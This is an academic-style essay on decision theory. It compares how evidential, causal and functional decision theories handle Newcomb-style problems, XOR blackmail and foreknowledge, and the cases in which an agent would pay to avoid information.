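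Dziurosz-Serafinowicz assumes that the final acts are not evidence about the states. This is true of betting on a coin but not of choosing boxes without having looked, so his result doesn't extend to the announced version of Newcomb's problem. An evidentialist wouldn't use a rule based on causal expected value anyway.

### Newcomb with Looking

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* does the calculation for an agent that can look into the opaque box before it chooses. This requires deciding how EDT should treat a choice the agent hasn't yet reached, and the paper defines two versions. Action-evidential decision theory treats only the next act as evidence about what the agent will observe next. Policy-evidential decision theory treats the agent's whole plan as evidence, including what it would do later. The two agree when only one choice remains.

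In "Newcomb with Looking", the agent first decides whether to look, then takes one box or both. The predictor is wrong about the choice of boxes 1% of the time. The agent initially thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, and the decision to look is not itself evidence either way. There are six possible plans.

| Plan | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value | Causal value |
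|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then one-box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, then two-box | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't look, one-box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, two-box | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Look, and one-box only if the box is full | $500,500 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| Look, and one-box only if the box is empty | $500,500 | $500,500 | $500,500 |

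Once the agent has looked, both versions of EDT recommend two-boxing, as in the transparent problem. So an agent that plans ahead can expect to follow only one of the four plans that involve looking, which is to look and then two-box.

The action-evidential agent values looking and then two-boxing at $501,000. When it considers looking, it doesn't yet treat its later two-boxing as evidence about the box's contents, so it expects to find the box full half the time. It values not looking and one-boxing at $990,000, because the choice of boxes is then its next act and counts as evidence. The agent therefore doesn't look, and it would pay up to $489,000 to keep the box shut.

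The policy-evidential agent conditions on the whole plan. An agent that looks and then two-boxes has a 1% chance of finding the box full, so that plan is worth $11,000, compared with $990,000 for not looking. The agent would therefore pay up to $979,000 not to look. It would pay up to the same amount to avoid the announcement, since both calculations treat the later two-boxing as evidence from the start. Looking and then one-boxing would also be worth $990,000, so the agent would pay not to look only because it can't rely on itself to one-box afterwards.

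A causal agent is indifferent to looking because it values two-boxing at $501,000 whether it looks or not. The paper's standard for judging a theory is how much money it brings in, and by that standard an agent should be indifferent to looking and should one-box either way. Neither version of EDT does both, and neither does CDT.

Planning one thing and then preferring another when the time comes is a form of dynamic inconsistency, a common charge against both EDT and CDT. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues in its abstract that, under the assumptions that support this charge, every theory that meets two attractive postulates has a similar problem. If so, an EDT agent's refusal to look is a weaker reason to prefer a rival theory.

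Whether the action-evidential agent refuses to look depends on its starting beliefs. Suppose it is practically certain that it will one-box, and so gives a full box a probability of 99%. If the predictor still errs 1% of the time about either act, the agent values one-boxing without looking at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. It values looking and then two-boxing at 0.99 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $991,000, so it looks. It has made the naive agent's mistake of forecasting what it will see without considering what it plans to do next. The policy-evidential agent can't make this mistake, so policy-evidential decision theory is the better model of an agent that understands how the predictor works.

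Treating the whole plan as evidence also leads to stranger advice. In another example from the same paper, half the population carries a parasite that makes people fond of cats. An agent can pay a doctor to remove it, which lowers the agent's utility by 4, or risk being ill, which would lower it by 10. If it stays away from the doctor, it may meet a kitten, which carriers are more likely to pet. Both versions of EDT would leave the kitten alone, since petting it would be evidence of carrying the parasite. The action-evidential agent values staying away at about −4.3, so it sees the doctor. The policy-evidential agent, even before it meets a kitten, treats its plan not to pet one as evidence that it is healthy. It therefore values staying away at about −3.5 and doesn't see the doctor.

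### News that the agent gives itself

An agent that pays not to be told has worked out that it will one-box if it hears nothing. If the predictor is perfect, the agent can infer from this that the box is full, so it seems to have learned what it paid to avoid hearing.

The agent's plan still works because its knowledge comes from a forecast of its own act, not from a report of the prediction. It is in the same position as if it had heard from the time traveller who watched it choose. EDT therefore still recommends one-boxing, provided that the agent has some doubt about the forecast.

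Skyrms raises a related difficulty for evidentialists who want EDT to recommend two-boxing. Some of them, including Jeffrey, suggested that an agent about to one-box should take that decision into account and calculate again. The decision might already reveal everything about the agent that the predictor relied on. The act would then no longer be evidence about the box, and EDT would recommend taking both. Skyrms calls this claim dubious but grants it for the sake of argument, and asks why the agent should calculate again. The knowledge that it has decided is free information, and an EDT agent doesn't always want free information. If recalculating would lead the agent to two-box, it expects recalculating to leave it poorer, so by its own standard it should act on its first answer.

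## Other cases in which being informed leaves an agent worse off

An EDT agent would also pay to avoid true information in some cases other than Newcomb's problem. In some of these, as in the announced version of Newcomb's problem, the agent's act is evidence about something it cares about until it receives the information. In the rest, the act becomes such evidence only after the agent receives the information.

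### News that stops the act from being evidence

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, describes a small version of Newcomb's problem. Box A holds $10 or nothing, box B holds $1, and Mary can take either box A alone or both boxes. The predictor is right 90% of the time, so EDT values taking A alone at $9 and taking both at $2. Mary types her choice into a computer, then sees what is in the boxes before anyone reads what she typed and while she is slightly unsure what it was. Whatever she sees, she would then rather have typed "both", which is worth $1 more, and she can foresee this while typing "A".

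Arntzenius thinks a rational agent should never be in this position. He proposes Weak Desire Reflection, the principle that an agent should want something now exactly as much as it expects to want it after merely learning more. He argues that an agent should surely follow the advice of a friend who shares its values and initial beliefs but knows more, like the friend who has seen inside the opaque box. The agent's better-informed future self is in the same position as such a friend.

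EDT violates the principle because of how conditional probabilities change. An agent's present probability for X must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have after each possible message m:

P(X) = Σ P(m) × P(X | m)

The average of P(X | m) over the messages m, weighted by P(m), equals P(X), but the same weighted average of P(X | act, m) can differ from P(X | act). Before Mary looks, the probability that box A contains $10 is 0.8 higher conditional on her taking A alone than on her taking both. After she looks, the two probabilities are equal, whatever she sees. CDT uses the probability that the $10 is there, unconditional on her act, so its ranking doesn't reverse.

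Mary gets her news too late for it to harm her, but the agent in a problem devised by the philosopher Derek Parfit gets news early enough for it to be fatal. The agent is stranded in the desert, and the only driver who passes will take it to town if she expects it to pay her on arrival. She can't enforce payment. Suppose that she wants $1,000, that she is right 99% of the time about whether people will pay, and that dying is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

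An agent that reaches town knows that it has been rescued. Paying would cost $1,000 and would no longer be evidence of anything it cares about, so EDT recommends keeping the money. CDT agrees, because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. The driver can usually foresee this, so the expected results for agents that would and wouldn't pay are:

Would pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

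Wouldn't pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the hitchhiker as a problem in which functional decision theory earns more than either EDT or CDT.

However, only the EDT agent dies because of what it would learn. Suppose the agent had to authorise the payment while too delirious to know whether it was in the car or still on the sand, and the driver could collect only in town. Authorising it would then be strong evidence of having been rescued, so an EDT agent would do so. It would pay up to $979,010 to decide in ignorance. A CDT agent would refuse even then, so ignorance wouldn't help it.

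The rescued hitchhiker is in much the same position as an agent who sees a full box in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. The main difference is that a hitchhiker whom the driver leaves behind has nothing further to decide.

### News that turns the act into evidence

Arntzenius also devised a betting example that works the other way round. *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post about the argument that EDT must be right because its followers end up richer, gives the odds. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. The agent has to back one team. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. With no further information, EDT and CDT both recommend the Yankees:

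V(back the Yankees) = 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70

V(back the Red Sox) = 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70

Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells it whether it will win its bet, but not which team will win the game. The forum post *Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds* rearranges the payoffs accordingly:

| | The agent wins its bet | The agent loses its bet |
|---|---|---|
| **Backs the Yankees** | $1 | −$2 |
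| **Backs the Red Sox** | $2 | −$1 |

An agent that follows EDT backs the Red Sox whatever the predictor says. If it hears "you will win", it prefers winning $2 on the Red Sox to winning $1 on the other team. If it hears "you will lose", it prefers losing $1 on the Red Sox to losing $2 on the other team. Because the Red Sox are the weaker team, the agent loses an average of $0.70 a game. Before hearing the prediction, it would pay up to $1.40 a game to avoid hearing it.

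Over 1,000 games, the totals are as follows.

| | After "you will win" | After "you will lose" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always backs the Yankees** | 900 × $1 = $900 | 100 × (−$2) = −$200 | $700 |
| **Always backs the Red Sox** | 100 × $2 = $200 | 900 × (−$1) = −$900 | −$700 |

Backing the Red Sox is better by $1 after either announcement, but an agent that does so hears the bad announcement nine times as often as one that backs the other team. Good's theorem fails here, as in Newcomb's problem, because the probability of each announcement depends on the act.

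Before the announcement, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning whichever team the agent backs. After the agent is told "you will win", the Yankees are certain to win if the agent backs them and certain to lose if it doesn't. The bet has become perfect evidence about a game it can't affect, because the announcement depends on both the bet and the game. Similarly, if a college admits students for either good grades or athletic talent, poor grades among its students are a sign of athletic talent, even if grades and talent are unrelated in the population. The announcement in the betting example opens a path between the bet and the game, whereas learning the prediction in the announced Newcomb problem blocks a path between the act and the money.

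Neither announcement rules out an act, whereas "you will one-box" rules out two-boxing. The agent could win or lose with either team, so every conditional probability that EDT needs is defined. An evidentialist therefore can't avoid the verdict by treating acts with probability zero differently.

*Why ain'cha rich?* says that CDT agents outperform EDT agents in this example. This is true of a CDT agent that stays 90% confident that the Yankees will win, since it backs them every time. But a CDT agent may also learn from the announcement. After "you will win", the Yankees win if and only if the agent backs them, so its confidence that they will win should equal its confidence that it will back them. CDT then recommends backing them only if the agent is more than two-thirds confident that it will do so. After "you will lose", CDT recommends the Yankees only if the agent is more than two-thirds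 confident that it will back the Red Sox. A CDT agent that was sure it would back the Yankees would therefore change its mind on hearing "you will lose".

In *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, Ahmed and Price (2011) defend EDT with two objections. One is that the example is subtly incoherent, and it draws on the philosopher Michael Dummett's discussion of when a person can coherently believe in backward causation. To see a tension of this kind, suppose the agent hears the announcement and then tosses a fair coin to decide which team to back. After "you will win", it backs the Yankees half the time, so they win half of those games. After "you will lose", it backs the Red Sox half the time, so the Yankees again win half. If the predictor is perfect and the coin is fair, the Yankees therefore win 50% of all games, not 90%. The example is consistent for an agent that always backs the same team,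 but EDT then has to evaluate a bet that the agent never makes.

Their other objection is that Arntzenius averages the returns over the wrong population of acts. On one reading, an agent that has heard "you will win" should compare itself only with others that heard the same. Among those, the ones that backed the Red Sox won $2 and the ones that backed the Yankees won $1. This resembles the causalist's defence of two-boxing. As Isaacs and Levinstein describe it, causalists do better than evidentialists among people who walk into a room with the million, and also among people who walk into a room without it. Evidentialists reject that comparison, but they can consistently accept the one about bets, because the agent in the betting example knows which group it is in and the agent in the ordinary Newcomb problem doesn't. The objection therefore justifies EDT's bet once the agent has heard the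 news, but the agent would still have paid $1.40 to avoid hearing it.

### A letter that costs money

The same kind of selection can produce a form of extortion. In a case that Soares and Fallenstein call XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "one or the other but not both", an agent hears a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. A predictor known for her honesty learns whether the rumour is true and predicts how the agent would respond to a letter from her. She sends the letter if exactly one of the following is true: the house is sound and the agent will pay her $1,000 on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and the agent won't pay. The letter explains this rule.

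An agent that receives the letter and trusts the predictor completely can infer that if it pays, the house is sound, and if it refuses, the house is infested. EDT therefore recommends paying, since the agent expects to lose $1,000 if it pays and $1,000,000 if it refuses. CDT recommends refusing, because paying can't affect whether there are termites.

Suppose one house in ten has termites. Out of 1,000 agents that would pay, 100 have termites and receive no letter. The other 900 have sound houses, receive the letter and pay $1,000 each. Out of 1,000 agents that would refuse, the 100 with termites receive the letter and the 900 with sound houses hear nothing. The average losses are:

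Would pay: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,900

Would refuse: 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

An agent's willingness to pay affects whether it receives the letter, but not whether it has termites. An EDT agent thinking about this before any letter came would prefer to be one that refuses to pay. If it knew that it would pay on receiving a letter, it would spend up to $900 to stop such letters from reaching it.

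The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If her forecasts of the agent's response are wrong 1% of the time and she acts on them, the probability of termites after the letter arrives is about 0.1% if the agent pays and 92% if it refuses. The expected cost is then about $2,100 for paying and about $917,000 for refusing.

An evidentialist can correctly point out that no agent that received a perfect predictor's letter and paid has ever had termites. The agent knows that it has received the letter, so this comparison is as fair as the one about bets. But paying is harder for an evidentialist to defend than one-boxing. In Newcomb's problem, agents disposed to one-box leave with more money than agents disposed to two-box, which an evidentialist can cite in defence of EDT. Agents disposed to pay the blackmailer, however, have termites just as often as other agents and end up with $1,000 less whenever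 their houses are sound.

### Paying for more bad news

Isaacs and Levinstein propose a case that needs no predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin in private. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. While he waits, he goes through two rounds, in each of which a light flashes red or green. The light has a 90% chance of being red if the coin landed tails and a 90% chance of being green if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later flash will also be red. His captors then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

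If John never pays, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he pays, some red lights come from the rigged device and carry no information about the coin. Isaacs and Levinstein calculate that the probability of torture is then about 86.7%. Because this is lower, EDT recommends paying, as long as torture is bad enough to outweigh a dollar or two. CDT recommends keeping the money, because paying can't change how the coin landed.

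The improvement comes from the extra red lights that rigging produces. Suppose there are 200 prisoners, 100 of whom will be tortured. If none of them pays, those 100 see 180 red lights in total and the other 100 see 20, so 90% of red lights appear to someone who will be tortured. If all of them pay whenever they can, rigging adds nine red lights to each group, and the proportion falls to 189/218, or about 86.7%. There are still 100 victims, and the prisoners have paid $218 for 18 extra red lights, which make each red light slightly weaker evidence of torture.

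Before the first round, John's choice is no evidence about the coin. It becomes evidence once he sees the red light, because whether he sees red depends on both the coin and his habit of rigging the device. The case is therefore of the same kind as the bets and the blackmail. An EDT prisoner who knew that he would pay on seeing red would expect to spend $1.09, and would pay up to that much for a blindfold.

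Isaacs and Levinstein think this case is stronger than earlier ones. They find it odd that Arntzenius uses predictions about whether bets will win and that his argument is only about long-run tendencies. In a more complicated example by Ian Wells, an EDT agent is guaranteed to end up poorer than a CDT agent, but Isaacs and Levinstein object that the two agents have different credences about what they will do and so don't face the same problem. They accept XOR blackmail as evidence against EDT, but it needs an exotic predictor, and the agent doesn't directly tamper with a signal to get better news. In their own "Optional Newcomb", an agent pays not to see the money, but this at least prevents a later choice that it now considers bad. John's dollar affects only what he will see, not any later choice.

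They also argue that the tickle defence can't help. According to that defence, an agent can notice the desires and beliefs that are leading it to an act, after which the act provides no further evidence. But in John's case, the number of red lights depends on whether he actually pays, and noticing an inclination to pay doesn't replace the information about whether he does. They concede that a ratifiability requirement, which tests a choice on the assumption that the agent has made it, would plausibly change the verdict, but they doubt such requirements on other grounds.

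The argument depends on how John should reason when he doesn't know which round he is in. According to a minority view called the Relevance Limiting Thesis, John learns from seeing red now only that he sees red at least once. Of the 200 prisoners, 99 of those who will be tortured and 19 of the others see red at least once, whether or not they pay. The probability of torture is then about 84% either way, so EDT recommends keeping the dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid the issue by having a second coin decide which round's light is bright and which is dim. John then never has the same experience twice, and their figures of 90% and 86.7% hold on all the major views. For readers who think memory loss is itself a failure of rationality, they suggest replacing John's other round with a twin who is sure to choose as he does.

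Their claim to have a cleaner case seems right, at least about the reason for paying. Paying costs very little, but it makes nobody richer, safer or better placed for a later decision. An evidentialist could still insist that John should care about his probability of torture given everything he knows, and that paying lowers this probability.

The table compares the cases from the standpoint of an EDT agent that foresees what it will do. It uses the probabilities assumed above and leaves out John's risk of torture, which is the same either way.

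| Case | Effect of the news on the act as evidence | Expected result without the news | Expected result with the news | Most the agent would pay to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced Newcomb, perfect predictor, agent blames the predictor for any mismatch | Removes it | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |
| Hitchhiker | Removes it | −$10,990 | −$990,000 | $979,010 |
| Yankees and Red Sox | Creates it | $0.70 | −$0.70 | $1.40 |
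| XOR blackmail | Creates it | −$100,000 | −$100,900 | $900 |
| John's red light | Creates it | $0 | −$1.09 | $1.09 |

### An offer that exploits causal decision theory

CDT avoids most of these losses, but it can still be exploited. In Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer's "adversarial offer", a seller lets an agent buy at most one of two closed boxes for $1. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the agent wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

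The seller can predict the purchase of at most one box, so at least one of them must contain $3. The agent's probabilities that each box is full therefore add up to at least 1, and at least one of the two must be 50% or higher. CDT holds these probabilities fixed when it evaluates a purchase. It values the more promising box at $1.50 or more, which gives an expected profit of at least $0.50, so the agent buys. But there is a 75% chance that the seller foresaw this purchase and left that box empty. The agent's actual expected result is:

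0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

EDT conditions on the purchase, gets the same figure and declines.

The CDT agent loses this money only if the seller keeps her prediction secret. If she announced it before the sale, the agent would know that a box she hadn't expected it to buy contained $3, and would buy that box for a profit of $2. A seller who predicts perfectly couldn't make a true announcement, because the agent would always buy a box that she had said it wouldn't buy.

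The CDT agent might pay to avoid having the choice at all. In a further version, the seller, whose prediction is already fixed, offers on the day before the sale to cancel it for $0.20. The agent foresees that it will buy a box and expects to lose $0.25, so CDT recommends paying for the cancellation. The agent loses $0.20 for certain, although it could have kept its money by refusing both offers. It pays to avoid the sale because of what it would do if the sale went ahead, much as an EDT agent pays to avoid news because of what it would do after hearing it.

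### Knowledge caused by future events

Some philosophers think CDT also has trouble with news from the future. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, directs this challenge at David Lewis, who defended CDT. Lewis held that an agent's credence in an outcome should normally match what it takes the objective chance to be. But he made an exception for an agent with more direct evidence. For example, an agent with a crystal ball that shows how a fair coin will land should believe the crystal ball.

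In Price's example, God offers a free bet on a fair coin. A winning bet pays $100 on heads and $50 on tails. Satan then truthfully reveals that when the agent bets, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time. If the agent goes by the chances, heads is worth $50 and tails $25. If it goes by Satan's evidence, heads is worth $1 and tails $49.50. Under Lewis's exception, tails is the better bet.

Price then adds the option of not betting. Satan's information now concerns only what happens if the agent bets, and Lewis's version of CDT doesn't allow probabilities conditional on the agent's act. The theory therefore seems to recommend heads, based on the chances. Price argues that Lewis has no good response, because recommending heads in both games contradicts his exception and recommending tails in both contradicts his decision theory. Giving different advice in the two games is implausible, since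 the agent has no reason to refuse a free bet and the option to refuse shouldn't affect which bet is better. Lewis thought that foreknowledge of chance events was a harder problem for decision theory than Newcomb's, and said he had no firm views about it.

In another version, the coin determines whether an opaque box will contain $1,000,000, and 99% of agents who one-box find that the coin landed tails and the box is full. The payoffs and conditional probabilities are then those of Newcomb's problem with a 99% predictor. Price recommends one-boxing. He proposes that calling an outcome causally dependent on an act just means that an expert agent would treat the act as evidence for the outcome when deciding whether to perform it. On this view, the act influences the coin, and CDT and EDT agree. Price also allows a more conventional notion of causation, but thinks that a rational choice should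 then follow the evidence rather than causation.

Price denies that this proposal implies that people can prevent cancer by not smoking when a gene causes both smoking and cancer. He argues that an agent in that situation makes a mistake about probability if it treats its own choice as evidence of the gene. He relies partly on the tickle defence, according to which an agent that has noticed its urge to smoke learns nothing more about the gene from its decision.

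In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that news from the future creates no new problem for CDT. Suppose a bet costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads. An oracle, who perceives future events as other people remember past ones, says that the coin will land tails. A version of CDT that uses the 50% chance values the bet at $25 and recommends taking it, although the agent knows the bet will lose. Gallow argues that the bet has no influence on the coin, so when the agent imagines betting, it should hold fixed the result of the toss as well as its chance. The bet is then worth −$50, and CDT recommends refusing it.

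This correction also partly answers Price. In the game with the option not to bet, an agent that holds the toss fixed should bet on tails whenever its credence in tails is above two-thirds. If tails is 99% likely when it bets and 50% likely when it doesn't, its credence is that high when it is more than about 34% confident that it will bet. An agent that has been offered free money should be at least that confident. CDT then recommends tails in both games without conditioning on the bet. In the version with boxes, however, Gallow's approach recommends two-boxing, because the choice doesn't influence the coin.

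So the disagreement remains where the news links the agent's act to something outside its control. In one of Gallow's examples, Santa has left a toy in one of two parcels and coal in the other. The agent may put a decorative sticker on either its own parcel or its sister's, and the oracle says that the parcel with the sticker will contain the toy. EDT recommends putting the sticker on one's own parcel, and would recommend paying up to $90 to do so if the toy were worth more than that. Gallow thinks the agent has no reason to prefer putting the sticker on one parcel rather than the other. Somebody who could see inside the parcels would regard the $90 as wasted, whichever one held the toy.

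Gallow stipulates that the sticker can't affect what Santa has already done. Price's definition of causation puts this in question, so the example doesn't refute him. But Price would have to allow that a sticker can cause a toy to have been in a parcel the night before, and many people will find this harder to accept than CDT's indifference.

Foreknowledge can also make EDT give bad advice when the act does cause the outcome. In an example that Gallow discusses, a pauper is about to go into battle. Armour would raise his chance of survival from 10% to 90% but cost his life savings. Gallow gives survival a value of 10 and the savings a value of 1. Without news, EDT values buying the armour at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and not buying it at 0.1 × 10 + 1 = 2. If the oracle tells the pauper that he will survive, EDT values buying at 10 and not buying at 11. If she tells him that he will die, the values are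 0 and 1. EDT recommends keeping the savings in both cases, because once he has the news, buying armour is no longer evidence that he will survive, although it still protects him. A pauper who followed EDT and always consulted a truthful oracle would therefore always fight without armour, and his chance of surviving a battle would be 10% instead of 90%.

CDT's advice to the pauper depends on what he expects to do. Once he is told "you will survive", it recommends buying armour if he is more than 20% confident that he will buy it, and keeping his savings otherwise. Gallow agrees that this sensitivity is a fault, but says that CDT already has it in cases without foreknowledge. In one of these, Death waits in whichever of two cities he predicted the agent would visit, so the more confident the agent is of going to one city, the better the other looks. Gallow still thinks CDT is right about the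 armour's value. If the pauper buys it and lives, it very probably saved him. Knowing that he will survive isn't the same as knowing that he will survive whether or not he wears armour.

Gallow's last example is close to the announced version of Newcomb's problem. An agent can take $1 or $100, and the oracle says that it will take the $1. Gallow thinks it should take the $100. He compares the agent to someone who knows he will sleep through an important meeting. The sleeper can't justify staying in bed by saying that he will miss the meeting anyway, since he knows this only because he knows he will stay in bed. Similarly, the agent's knowledge that it will take the $1 depends on its doing so. As it forms the intention to take the $100, it should become less confident in the prophecy, until it is nearly certain that the oracle was wrong or that it misremembered what she said.

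This advice is easy to follow when the agent has to doubt only the oracle. Reuben Stern's decision theory has more trouble with such cases because it holds foreknowledge fixed while the agent deliberates. As Gallow points out, if the oracle says "you will take the $100", the agent has to evaluate taking only the $1 while also taking only the $100. In the announced version of Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent could also doubt the prediction, as Gallow's agent does, and if it did so after being told "you will one-box", it would take one box.

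## Whether to choose before the news, and whether the regret counts against the theory

An agent that pays not to hear the announcement gets the million, but it would do better to hear it for free and take one box anyway. It could do so by binding itself in advance, keeping to a resolution, or choosing as if it had heard nothing. Only an agent that trusts the messenger far more than the predictor needs one of these remedies, because EDT tells it to two-box after either announcement.

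### Binding oneself

An agent binds itself by giving up its ability to choose later. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, imagines an agent that writes its decisions on a card, gives the card to a proxy, and watches from a soundproof cell while the proxy carries them out. In the announced version, the card would read "take one box, whatever the announcement". A perfect predictor foresees what the proxy will do, fills the opaque box and truthfully announces one-boxing, so the agent gets $1,000,000. Without the card, it would get $1,000. EDT would therefore advise the agent to pay up to $999,000 for the proxy, the same maximum it would pay to prevent the announcement.

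The card has to commit the agent to one-boxing after either announcement. If it commits the agent to one-boxing after "you will one-box" but lets it two-box after "you will two-box", the agent will do whichever it is told, and a perfect predictor could truthfully make either announcement. With transparent boxes, the commitment only has to cover seeing a full box, because Omega's rule there concerns only what the agent would do in that case. The agent can safely remain free to take the $1,000 if the box is empty.

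Binding also requires advance notice. As with paying for silence, CDT recommends signing the card only before the prediction, while EDT recommends it up to the announcement. After the announcement, the agent prefers to two-box, so it has no reason to sign.

Yudkowsky and Soares use binding to distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. A CDT agent would gladly commit to one-boxing before the prediction, but it would see no point in committing not to smoke, because abstaining doesn't prevent the cancer. An EDT agent would value both commitments as good news, unless the tickle defence shows that abstaining is no evidence about the lesion. So an EDT agent can have its own reason to bind itself, but that reason may also lead it to make commitments that achieve nothing.

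### Keeping a resolution

Resolute choice doesn't use the proxy. In Greene's account of Edward McClennen's theory, an agent that finds a plan best resolves to follow it, and later acts on that resolution even if another act then looks better. Greene compares the resolution to an anchor, because the agent keeps judging its acts by how they looked when it made the resolution. David Gauthier had proposed a more general rule. If following a plan maximises expected utility at one time, the agent should carry out its part of the plan at a later time. The rule doesn't specify the earlier time, but in the announced version EDT favours one-boxing if the agent evaluates the plan before the announcement and two-boxing if it evaluates the plan afterwards.

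An EDT agent that knew the rules in advance would resolve to one-box whatever it was told. If it could be relied on to keep that resolution, a perfect predictor would announce one-boxing and the agent would leave with the million. But Greene points out that someone who first hears of the problem when offered the boxes has had no chance to make such a resolution. An EDT agent that learned the rules and the announcement together would therefore two-box.

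Gauthier later weakened his rule to say that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. This revised rule fails in the announced version. After "you will one-box", an agent that sticks to its plan gets $1,000,000 and is better off for having made the plan. After "you will two-box", sticking to the plan would get it nothing, compared with $1,000 if it had never planned to one-box, so it gives up the plan. This makes it a do-as-told agent, and the predictor can choose whether to pay it $1,000,000 or $1,000.

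It is doubtful that an EDT agent could be resolute while still following EDT. The agent can foresee that after hearing "you will one-box", it will expect $1,000 more from two-boxing, and EDT gives no weight to the resolution itself. Wells, following the philosopher John Pollock, counts something as an option only if the agent is certain that it would succeed if it tried. An agent that expects to follow EDT at the last step isn't certain that it would keep its resolution, so "listen, then one-box" is not an option for it. If it does keep the resolution, it has stopped following EDT, even though EDT recommended making the resolution.

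*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a post on Wolfgang Schwarz's blog, discusses a similar conflict between plans and acts in CDT, using Arif Ahmed's "Newcomb Insurance" as the example. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. After choosing, but before learning what is in the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The predictor is almost always right, so CDT recommends betting that the forecast was right. But whether the agent one-boxed or two-boxed, this bet leaves it $50 poorer than if it had made the opposite box choice and the opposite bet, whatever the forecast was.

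The post denies that this is a flaw in CDT, because an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its later choices as it would another person's. Two prisoners who betray each other would both have done better by keeping quiet, but neither could have brought that about alone. The post defends CDT, but an evidentialist could use the same argument. If an agent has no control over its later choice, EDT can hardly be blamed when the agent fails to carry out a plan it couldn't choose. The argument also counts against resolute choice, which assumes that an agent can settle its later act by deciding on it now.

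### Choosing as if one had not heard

Updateless choice doesn't require any warning. One example is Christopher Meacham's "cohesive decision theory", which tells an agent to act as it would have bound itself to act. As Greene presents it, the agent evaluates comprehensive strategies, each of which specifies an act for every decision problem, and it does so using the credences it had before it received any evidence:

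value of a strategy = Σ ic(world : strategy) × u(world)

Here ic is the agent's initial credence and u is the utility of a world. Meacham leaves open whether the colon stands for an evidential or a causal connection. On the evidential reading, the strategy of one-boxing whatever is announced is a sure sign of a full box, so it is worth $1,000,000. The strategy of two-boxing whatever is announced is worth $1,000. The agent therefore one-boxes even if it first learns of the problem from the announcement.

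The causal reading is harder to apply. A one-boxing strategy can affect the prediction only if the predictor has not yet made it, and an agent without any evidence doesn't know the date. Greene calculates that with a nearly perfect predictor, an agent following the causal version takes both boxes if its initial probability of being located before the prediction is below 0.001. He suspects there may be no way to specify this probability. But he also rejects the evidential reading, because it implies that people in the smoking lesion problem shouldn't smoke. An evidentialist is more likely to accept this implication, or to deny it with the tickle defence.

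Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose as a rival to both EDT and CDT, treats a choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The agent asks which output would have the best results. An accurate predictor has in effect worked out the same function, so an agent that imagines a different output also imagines a different prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two to a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe that are working out the same sum. In their notation, the agent performs the act a that maximises:

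E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

V is the payoff, P is the agent's beliefs, G is a graph of what depends on what, and x is what the agent has observed. An EDT agent conditions its beliefs on x. An FDT agent uses x only to identify which output it is choosing, such as what the function returns for the input "full box". When it sees a full box and considers taking both boxes, it imagines a situation where it would probably have seen an empty box, so it takes only the full one.

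In the announced version, the function has two possible inputs, and the agent can't evaluate its response to one without considering its response to the other. Of the four response policies, only one-boxing on both inputs guarantees the million, so that is the best policy. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version of FDT that compares whole policies this way, although they use the simpler version in their examples.

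An FDT agent doesn't need advance notice, but it must know how the prediction depends on its decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares assume the agent already has a graph with this information. They say that working out such a graph from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

If an EDT agent were offered the chance to become an FDT agent for this one problem, it would accept before the announcement and refuse afterwards. Wells treats cases like this as a separate worry about EDT, because the theory advises the agent to make sure it follows some other theory. This agent doesn't expect to become irrational, lose information or change its values, any of which can make such advice sensible. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the correct decision theory should endorse its own use.

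### The case for leaving the $1,000 behind

The main argument for these remedies is that agents who adopt them end up richer. Evidentialists often defend one-boxing in the ordinary problem on the same grounds, but Greene objects that EDT's success doesn't generalise. When agents can see into both boxes, EDT and CDT agents both tend to end up poor, and followers of some third theory can ask both why they aren't rich. They could ask the same of an agent that relied on the messenger in the announced version. Greene thinks we should judge decision theories by their success, and calls theories built on this principle "success-first".

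Greene compares a decision theorist to a pharmacologist who tests whether a drug cures a disease. In Newcomb's problem, we could vary either the act or the theory. If we vary the act and hold the prediction fixed, two-boxing earns $1,000 more. If we vary the theory, and the predictor forecasts each group accurately, followers of a one-boxing theory tend to get $1,000,000 and followers of a two-boxing theory $1,000. Greene thinks people who disagree about Newcomb's problem are usually disagreeing about which experiment matters.

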